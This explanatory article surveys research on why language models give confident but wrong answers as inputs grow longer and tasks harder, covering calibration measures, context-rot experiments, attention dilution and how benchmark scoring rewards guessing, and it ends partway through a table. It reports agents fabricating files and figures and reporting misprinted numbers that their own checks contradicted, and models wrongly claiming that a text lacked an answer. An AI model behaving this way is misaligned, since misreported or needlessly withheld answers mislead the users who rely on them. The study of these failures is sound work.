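# Why language models give confident but wrong answers as context length and task complexity grow

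## What confidence, calibration, context and task complexity mean

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. People use language models to answer questions about long documents, search archives and write software. Models tend to make more errors when they have more text to read or more steps to complete, but the confidence of their answers often falls less than their accuracy, or not at all. Researchers call the match between confidence and accuracy calibration.

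A question about the U.S. Treasury's accounts for 1945 shows the problem on a small scale. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI systems an archive of 1,435 scanned Treasury volumes and 70 questions. One question asked for the combined balance of the states' unemployment trust accounts on 30 June 1945. The answer, $6,679,298,407.45, appears in a single table cell on page 668 of a 766-page volume, and one of its digits is faint. Each system tried three times. Of the 30 attempts, 11 were right and 16 returned $6,679,296,407.45, with the 8 read as a 6. Subtracting withdrawals from receipts shows that the digit is 8.

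All 16 wrong replies committed to a figure exact to the cent. The grading program looked only at that figure, so the study does not show how much doubt the surrounding sentences expressed, and the immediate cause was faint print rather than the size of the archive. Still, about three quarters of all failed attempts on the benchmark gave a wrong number, and most of the others gave no number at all. (The authors work at Veris AI, the company that built the simulated file store for the test.)

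### Tokens, context and agents

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The *context* is everything the model can read when it produces its next token: instructions, documents, the conversation so far, the results of any tools, and its own earlier output. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model accepts as context. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) loaded 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States into Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The collection came to about 923,000 tokens, just under that model's limit of one million. Even when a text fits in the window, the model may not use all of it equally well. *Context rot* is the usual name for a fall in reliability as the context grows while the task stays the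 same.

The systems in the Treasury test were *agents*, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools such as search, file reading or code execution and reading the results before the next step. An agent's context grows as it works, because every page it reads and every error message it gets is added. When the context gets too long, some agents replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called *compaction*.

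Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text by assigning a probability to every possible token. In the second, called post-training, developers adjust the model using examples of instructions and good replies, and rewards for answers that human raters prefer or an automatic check accepts. Rewarding whole answers can concentrate the model's probability on fewer options without making its answers more accurate.

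### Five measures of confidence

*Token probability* comes directly from the model's output. An answer usually has several tokens, so researchers combine their probabilities, often by the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. This score measures how probable particular words are at a particular point in a text, so it depends heavily on what comes before them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, across five open models and four sets of questions. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Accuracy was the same in both cases because the answers were the same. In *Confidence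 Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered a further problem with models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning has named an option, such as C, it biases the probability of that option in the final answer.

*P(True)* is the probability a model gives to "true" when a researcher shows it a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. Studies conflict on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A common test is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) scored between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models on questions about tables. For Gemini, it scored 0.507, far below the 0.812 for the confidence the model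 stated in its reply. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite for a Llama model, with P(True) scoring 0.673 and clearly beating stated confidence.

Another approach is to ask the same question many times and measure the share of samples that give the most common answer, on the assumption that a guessing model's answers will vary. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by participants in a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less and was right slightly more often. GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model, but the newer Treasury agents also repeated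 wrong answers. Tambi and colleagues got the same wrong number all three times for 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs. Agreement measures how stable a model's answer is, so it can't distinguish knowledge from a consistent misreading.

*Verbalized confidence* is the probability that a model states, when asked, that an answer is right. It is the easiest measure to collect and the one most studies use. Michael and colleagues collected it from 11 models on six sets of questions and found that confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The stated figures can be coarse. On one of the sets, 91% of those from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%. Confidence can also differ little between right and wrong answers. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, models gave the reference answer on average only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and gave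 both the same confidence in 46% of pairs.

None of these measures is established as the true measure of confidence. Ding tested three of them on GPT-4.1-mini with 50 GPQA questions and correlated each with whether the model's majority answer was right. The correlations were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to show which was best, and only 39 of the 50 questions had a usable verbalized figure. A claim that a model "was confident" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

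Most people who use a model see none of these numbers. They see wording. The natural measure here is the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong:

p(incorrect | strong expression) = wrong answers in strong wording ÷ all answers in strong wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models in five languages to include an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is", 15% of its answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 49% for the smaller one. These models date from 2024, and accuracy has risen since. The Llama models, however, were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak or strong, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the wording about whether an answer was right.

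The same study measured how far people rely on such wording. Bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an AI system's answer, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time. Multiplying reliance by the error rate gives a rough estimate of harm. In English, with 66% reliance and an 11% error rate for GPT-4o, a reader would accept a wrong answer in about 7.5% of strongly worded cases. This estimate does not give a rate for everyday use, because the two rates come from different questions and the researchers chose hard trivia so that people would rely on the system. Perhaps more troubling, participants relied even more on plain openings such as "The answer is…", which have no marker of certainty. Most people get this plain wording, because models rarely express confidence or doubt unless a prompt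 asks for it.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model has good calibration if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten, and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. The gaps are then averaged, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

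ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. *Overconfidence* is simpler:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

A negative overconfidence score means the model is underconfident. ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy but ignores their direction, so it can be high even when the overconfidence score is zero. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 60% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 90% confidence and gets 70% right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so its overconfidence score is zero, but its ECE is 20 points because each half is off by 20 points.

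*Discrimination*, which is separate from calibration, is the extent to which a model's confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. It is measured by the AUROC. A model that gives every answer 75% confidence and is right three times in four is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check. A model can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. If it gives 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one, and half its answers are wrong, it is grossly overconfident. A user could still separate the right answers from the wrong ones with a cut-off at 97%, but only if someone had already worked out where to set it.

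### How the gap grows

A model might be 90% accurate and 92% confident on short inputs, but 70% accurate on long ones. Whether it is more overconfident on long inputs depends on how much its confidence changes.

| Input | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Long, confidence unchanged | 70% | 92% | 22 points |
| Long, confidence lower | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

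The arithmetic follows from the definition:

change in overconfidence = change in confidence − change in accuracy

Suppose accuracy falls by 20 points. If confidence stays the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 20 points. If confidence falls from 92% to 80%, the gap still grows by 8 points, so the model has become less confident but more overconfident. Overconfidence can also grow with no loss of accuracy, if something in the longer input raises confidence alone. A finding that overconfidence rose therefore doesn't show whether accuracy fell or confidence rose. The difference matters because better reading would help if accuracy fell, while better self-assessment would help if confidence rose.

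Michael and colleagues measured a case in which confidence fell but the gap between confidence and accuracy still widened. They asked models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was close. For a guess within 20 years of the truth, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. For a guess within one year, confidence was 34.2% and the probability was 9.6%. Confidence fell by 46 points but accuracy fell by 82, so the models went from 11.5 points underconfident to 24.6 points overconfident.

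Average confidence also doesn't show whether confidence fell on the right answers, the wrong ones or both. In the last row of the table, the model might give every answer 80% confidence. Or it could still average 92% on its right answers and only 52% on its wrong ones. It is overconfident by 10 points in both cases, but only in the second can a user tell from the confidence which answers are more likely to be wrong.

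### Kinds of error

A *wrong answer* is any answer that does not match the truth. Some wrong answers are *fabrications*, which are specific answers about something the supplied documents do not contain. For example, in the Treasury test, Grok 4.7 cited a nonexistent file in one reply and gave the answer as 1234.56 in another. In about half of its failures, the figures did not appear in anything it had read.

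A *misunderstanding* is a wrong reading that later work depends on. One Treasury question asked how much certain State Department appropriations changed from fiscal 1923 to fiscal 1924. Seven attempts arrived at a 1923 total that was $90,000 too low and then subtracted correctly, so they gave a rise of $63,159.08 instead of a fall of $26,840.92. Checking the subtraction would not have revealed the mistake.

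An *inconsistency* is a conflict between parts of a model's output, or between its output and something it should agree with, such as the rest of a program. Tambi and colleagues found 30 failed replies in which the agent's own check pointed to the right figure but the agent still reported the misprinted one. Claude Opus 5.5 once wrote the correct total and then added, "My answer uses the printed figure."

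Much of the literature calls these errors "hallucination", a word that suggests invention and can mislead about what goes wrong when models answer questions about documents. When Hagar and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM about their TikTok collection, 12 of 40 replies contained at least one unsupported statement. A few replies had made-up quotations, but in most of the errors the tools confidently read more into the documents than they supported. For example, one reply presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers, and another described a document's intended audience when the document gave no hint of one. A fact-checker looking for invented names and dates would have missed most of these errors. The sample is small, a single author did the coding, and the tools are those of mid-2025, so the rates deserve little weight, but the kinds of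 error are useful to know.

*Abstention* means that a model declines to answer or says that the evidence does not settle the question. It is not one of these errors, but TreasuryQA Bench scores it the same as a wrong figure.

### Input length and task complexity

Input length is the number of tokens in the context. *Task complexity* is how much a task demands apart from input length: the number of steps that depend on one another, the rules an answer must satisfy, and the facts it must combine. Finding one sentence in a thousand pages is a simple task with a long input, while a logic puzzle can be complex even if it fits in a paragraph.

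In practice, context length and task complexity usually grow together. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions over 89,000 pages of Treasury Bulletins. The collection is long, and it is also difficult because it covers nearly a century. Units change between tables, footnotes qualify entries, and later issues revise earlier figures, so an agent has to find a number and then check whether it is still current. Agents built on the leading models of March 2026 averaged 34.1% when given the whole collection. Supplying the same documents in a cleaner, machine-readable form (made with Databricks' own tool) raised scores by a relative 16.1%, which suggests that legibility was a third factor.

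The results of Tambi and colleagues show how hard it is to separate the effects of context length and task complexity after the test has been run. All ten agents did best on questions about volumes of under 100 pages, but there were only four such questions, and they may have been easier for other reasons. Questions that drew on more documents were not reliably harder. Agents had the highest success rate (63%) on questions about a percentage change, most of which needed several documents, and the lowest (26%) on questions about the difference between two items in one year, nearly all of which could be answered from a single document.

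To attribute a failure to length, an experimenter has to keep the question and the relevant passage fixed and add only other text. Even then, the kind of text added matters as well as the amount, because some of it may be *distractors*, passages that resemble the relevant evidence but don't answer the question.

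## Why accuracy falls as the input gets longer

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early controlled experiment on whether the answer's position in the input affects accuracy. The researchers gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, which a search system had picked as the closest matches to the question that lacked the answer. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions and counted how often the model's output contained a correct answer.

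Models did best when the passage containing the answer came first or last and worst when it came in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against position is shaped like a U. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo got 88.3% of the questions right when it had only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% when it had no passages and had to rely on its training. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

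The inputs were short, since thirty passages of at most 100 tokens each fill only a few pages. A larger context window didn't improve accuracy, as the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored almost exactly the same as the 4,000-token version on inputs that fit in both.

The researchers also tested pure lookup by giving models 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking for the partner of one of them. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 made almost no errors, but several other models struggled with pairs in the middle of the list. Part of the problem was that these models process each token using only the tokens before it, so when the question comes last, they process the whole list before they reach the question. Putting the question both before and after the list made lookup nearly perfect. It hardly changed the pattern for the Wikipedia passages, so putting the question last can't explain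 the U-shape there.

In later models, the position of a fact affects accuracy differently. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, repeated the position experiment with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested one possible cause of the weakness in the middle: long training examples seldom teach a model that the crucial sentence could be anywhere. The study trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on synthetic questions whose answers depended on short segments within 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of text. Changing only the training data in this way made accuracy fall much less for facts in the middle.

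### Adding text while the task stays the same

In at least one simple lookup test from mid-2025, accuracy still fell as the input got longer, although the position of the answer no longer made a notable difference. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which reports the test, covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers put a sentence that answered a question (the "needle") into a long stretch of unrelated or loosely related text, then added more text while keeping the question and the needle the same. They tried eight input lengths and 11 needle positions.

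Accuracy fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. Chroma measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close to each other for texts with similar meanings. For each question the researchers wrote eight needles, some close to its wording and some only loosely related. The better models could match even the loosely related needles to their questions in short inputs, but their accuracy on those needles fell faster as the input got longer. The drop therefore came from the added text rather than from the difficulty of the pairs themselves.

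Accuracy fell when the input also contained distractors, which are passages that resemble the correct answer but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. Each distractor changed one detail: the advice came from a professor, or it was the worst advice, or the author no longer believed it. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with a larger effect on longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others, but Chroma did not establish why.

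All 18 models Chroma tested were better at finding a needle when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay. Chroma's researchers had expected the opposite, because a needle interrupts the argument of a coherent essay but should blend in among shuffled sentences. Both versions contain the same sentences and are the same length, so length can't be the only thing that affects accuracy.

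A more realistic test used 306 questions about chat histories. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the focused versions, which kept only the relevant parts, averaged about 300. Every model did much better on the focused versions. Extended reasoning before the answer raised scores on both but did not close the gap. In another test, models had to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one odd word among the repetitions. Copies became less exact as the text grew. (In that case the output grew along with the input, so the result says less about reading alone.)

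Chroma sells a database for retrieval (finding the relevant passages so that a model reads only those). This gives it a commercial interest in showing that long inputs reduce accuracy. But it published its code, and researchers who do not sell such a product have reported evidence for the basic finding.

### When the model can recite the evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy falls as the input gets longer even when the model can easily find the facts it needs. They put each problem's evidence at the start of the input and its question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programs (HumanEval). In a separate run, the researchers asked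 the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

At 30,000 tokens with essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B still recited 97% of the exam questions exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral 7B recited the programming tasks more reliably with the filler (91.0%) than without it (81.5%), but its success rate at writing the programs fell from 34.8% to zero.

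Recitation did get worse in some cases. Mistral's exact recitation of the exam questions fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens, so part of its accuracy loss there may have occurred simply because it failed to find the text. The recitation check is also limited, because a model that can copy a passage might still use it poorly when solving a problem. That gap between copying and using a passage is arguably the effect being studied. When the researchers had Mistral recite the evidence first and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt, its accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

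The abstract reports accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85%, meaning percentage points. Llama's loss on school mathematics at 30,000 tokens was below that range, at 12.3 points. Llama had the 85-point loss on the sums, where it started at 96% accuracy.

Du and colleagues then made the filler as bland as they could. In one run they replaced the essays with whitespace. In another they masked the filler so the model could not draw on those tokens, though the evidence and the question stayed just as far apart. In a third they put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows the change in accuracy at 30,000 tokens of filler, in percentage points.

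| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace first, evidence beside question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, programs | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
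| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, school mathematics | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, programs | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The researchers ran each experiment once, and Mistral's score on school mathematics with no filler varied between 64.2% and 70.6% from run to run. But every cell shows a loss, and many of the losses are large.

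In one example, the problem set x1 to 100 and x2 equal to x1, and asked for x3, defined as x2 plus 46. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces between the problem and the question, it correctly worked out that x2 was 100, but three lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

The three larger commercial models held up better than the two small ones, Llama and Mistral. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and between 1 and 7 points on the other tasks, and Gemini 2.0 improved at school mathematics. Claude was the exception, falling from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions. Random guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, so Claude's score suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the required form, which is a different problem from poor reasoning. The researchers did not run the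 recitation check on the commercial models, so the evidence for perfect retrieval comes only from the two small ones.

### Attention dilution

A common explanation for context rot is that relevant text loses influence as more text surrounds it. Language models use a mechanism called *attention*, which works in three steps:

1. For the token it is processing, the model calculates a score for every token in the context that it can draw on. A higher score means a closer match to what the current token needs.
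2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e raised to the token's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the tokens.
3. It takes a weighted average of the information that the tokens carry and passes the result on.

Because the weights must add up to 1, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one relevant token scores D points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

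weight = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

With D = 10, e^D is about 22,026, so the relevant token dominates a short context. As the context grows, the other tokens together outweigh it because there are so many of them.

| Tokens in context (n) | Weight if D = 10 | Weight if D = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The right-hand column suggests why loosely related needles might suffer sooner. If a weak match between question and evidence means a smaller D, the relevant token has less of a lead to lose. (Chroma's similarity measure is not the same thing as an attention score, so this is only an analogy.)

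The formula also shows why distractors can do more harm than neutral filler. If a distractor in a 1,000-token context scores as high as the relevant token, the two share the weight about equally, and the relevant token's weight falls from 0.96 to 0.49. Lowering the weight that far with neutral text alone would take about 22,000 tokens.

Real models are much less fragile than this toy case. They calculate attention in dozens of layers, each with many units, called heads, that score the tokens separately. A token that gets 2% of the weight in one head may get nearly all of it in another. A head can also copy the relevant information to a later token, where other layers can use it. Even a small weight on the right token can be enough if the information from the irrelevant tokens largely cancels out in the average. Training can also increase the score gap D. To keep a weight of 0.96 at a million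 tokens, D has to rise only from 10 to about 16.9, because each tenfold increase in length requires about 2.3 more points.

The masked runs tested the dilution explanation directly. Masking sets the weight of every filler token to zero, so n returns to its value in the short problem and no filler dilutes the evidence. Llama still lost between 19.6 and 50 points, and it did no better than with whitespace on any of the four tasks. Mistral did somewhat better with masking than with whitespace on three of the four, but it still lost between 7.9 and 34 points. Something other than dilution must have caused these losses. However, a long masked gap is unlike anything in ordinary training, and the gap itself may have reduced accuracy.

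### Position, distance and training

The masked runs left one thing different from the short problems, which was the distance between the evidence and the question. Distance matters to a model because of the way it keeps track of word order. Attention on its own ignores order, so developers add a *position encoding*. Llama and Mistral use a common type, rotary encoding, which turns the numbers representing each token through angles that grow with the token's position. When the model compares a token at position m with one at position n, each pair of numbers contributes an amount proportional to

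cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

Here φ depends on the content of the two tokens, and θ is a fixed speed of rotation that differs between pairs of dimensions. The score therefore depends on both the tokens' content and the distance between them. At distances that were rare or absent in training, the angles form combinations on which the model has had little training, and two well-matched tokens may get a low score.

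Developers often adjust a model's position numbering so that it can accept longer inputs. Liu and colleagues tested a model whose developers had compressed its position numbers to extend its window from 2,048 tokens to 16,384. Chroma's researchers used a related method to extend Alibaba's Qwen models from about 33,000 tokens to 131,000. Such methods let a model accept longer inputs, but they don't train it to use them.

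Models get little training on long inputs. MPT-30B, one of the models in *Lost in the Middle*, first trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 and then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192, so less than 5% of its initial training used the full length of its context window. *Lost in the Middle* also points to training as a cause in its results for encoder-decoder models, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. Their accuracy depended little on the position of the relevant information up to the lengths they had trained on, but beyond those lengths it showed the U-shape, falling when the information was in the middle. Du and colleagues likewise attribute the losses in their experiments to a positional bias that models acquire in training. The effects of position encoding and scarce training examples are hard to separate, because a distance between tokens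 causes problems mainly when it was rare in training.

How much of the damage does distance do? With whitespace as the filler, moving the evidence next to the question cut Llama's loss on the sums from 48 points to 20 and Mistral's loss on school mathematics from 30 to about 8. The loss was smaller in seven of the eight cases. But losses of 7 to 20 points remained, and distance can't easily explain them. Under rotary encoding the evidence and the question were exactly as far apart as in the short problem. The main difference was 30,000 tokens of whitespace that the model could still attend to, which brings dilution back as a candidate. (It may also simply be that tens of thousands of spaces are a bizarre input.)

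The masked runs show that dilution does not explain the whole drop in accuracy, and the runs with adjacent evidence show the same for distance. No run removed both at once, so "length alone" in the paper's title slightly overstates what the experiments support. Several causes probably add up, in proportions that differ by model and task. The content of the filler is one of them, since essays lowered accuracy more than whitespace did in all eight cases.

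### Scores in late 2026

These controlled studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models have since become much better at finding things in long inputs. Several developers report scores on a test called MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third of eight. This is harder than finding a single odd sentence because the other replies act as distractors.

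At one million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. R&D World reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3% in Google's own evaluation in November 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on inputs of between 512,000 and one million tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

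A newer and generally more capable model can be worse at using a long input. Claude Opus 4.7 scored far below Opus 4.6 on this test, although it was better at software engineering, according to figures from Anthropic's documentation that All Things How reproduces.

| Model | Score on the shorter inputs | Score on the longer inputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000 tokens) | 78.3% (1 million) | All Things How |
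| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% (1 million) | All Things How |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) | OpenAI |

The figures come from the developers, who choose their own settings, and the length ranges differ between companies, so scores can be compared only roughly between rows. In every row, the score is lower for the longer inputs. The difference is almost 18 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 4 for GPT-6 Astra.

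Results on a harder kind of task also look strong. In GraphWalks, a model gets a long list of links between points and has to trace them outward from a given start. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored 95.2% on this test with inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens, according to a Google figure reported in NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. Chroma points out that a longer input in this test means a larger network, so the task gets harder as the input grows. The test therefore can't isolate the effect of length, although the added difficulty makes a high score more impressive.

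Some companies are changing attention itself. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with a window of four million tokens and *sparse* attention, in which each token draws on only part of the context. This keeps n small in the dilution formula, provided that the model selects the right part. The company reports 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a set of tests mostly of finding and tracking facts. It also reports 84.5% and 68% on two tests of reasoning over long documents. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists an independent score of 81% for that model on long-context reasoning.

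Finding text in a long input may be nearly solved while reasoning over it is not, but the reasoning scores can't establish this. The questions are difficult in themselves, and without a score for the same questions on only the relevant pages, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from length. The high retrieval scores don't rule out a length problem either. MRCR asks a model to reproduce text, which Llama and Mistral could still do while their accuracy on the actual problems collapsed. A new model could have a similar weakness despite a near-perfect MRCR score, though the commercial models lost little accuracy when whitespace was added, which suggests that any such weakness would be milder.

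There is less independent testing than the developers' tables might suggest. Mai and Attia (2025) set up *HELM Long Context*, a public leaderboard at Stanford, because recent models lacked rigorous and comparable results. They chose tasks with hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers have released new models quickly since then. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases between 9 and 18 November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

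All of these tests measure accuracy rather than confidence, but Chroma did notice that models failed in different ways. When distractors were present, the GPT models often gave confident wrong answers, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that the text contained no answer. Such abstentions account for much of the gap between Claude's scores on the full and the focused chat histories. For example, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. That reply lowers the score as much as a confident wrong number would, so a fall in accuracy on longer inputs may come with more overconfidence or with more unnecessary doubt.

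## Why training and hard tasks produce confident errors

Models also give confident wrong answers to one-line questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace confident wrong answers to two stages of training. A model that learns to predict text produces false statements even if all the text is true. Developers then compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits doubt. Their 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revised the argument and added an experiment on four newer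 models.

### Errors from pretraining

*Pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, produces a *base model*. Some of the base model's errors repeat false statements in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will usually make errors even when its training text has none.

The proof links writing true statements to the easier job of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. A base model can serve as a classifier for this test: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements, then

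model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ

Here δ is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and each leads to errors in what the model writes. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, the model gives too little probability to a statement from the training distribution. When δ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements that the classifier rejects. If false statements also far outnumber true ones, nearly all of it goes to false ones.

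Birthdays fit this description because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern lets a model work out a date it has never seen. For arbitrary facts like these, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because they appear often. The reasoning comes from an estimate by Alan Turing, based on the idea that a sample with many items that appear only once has probably missed many others. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound on the error rate, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

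Other errors come from the way a model represents text. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Models receive such a word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues describe this as a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probability of whole groups of statements, so a model can meet it without expressing any doubt in its written answers. Biographies and obituaries usually state birthdays without hedging, so a base model that imitates them will probably state a made-up date the same way.

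### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine, including GPQA and the software-repair test SWE-bench, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four older benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining.

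Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the model's expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Then

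expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

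| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
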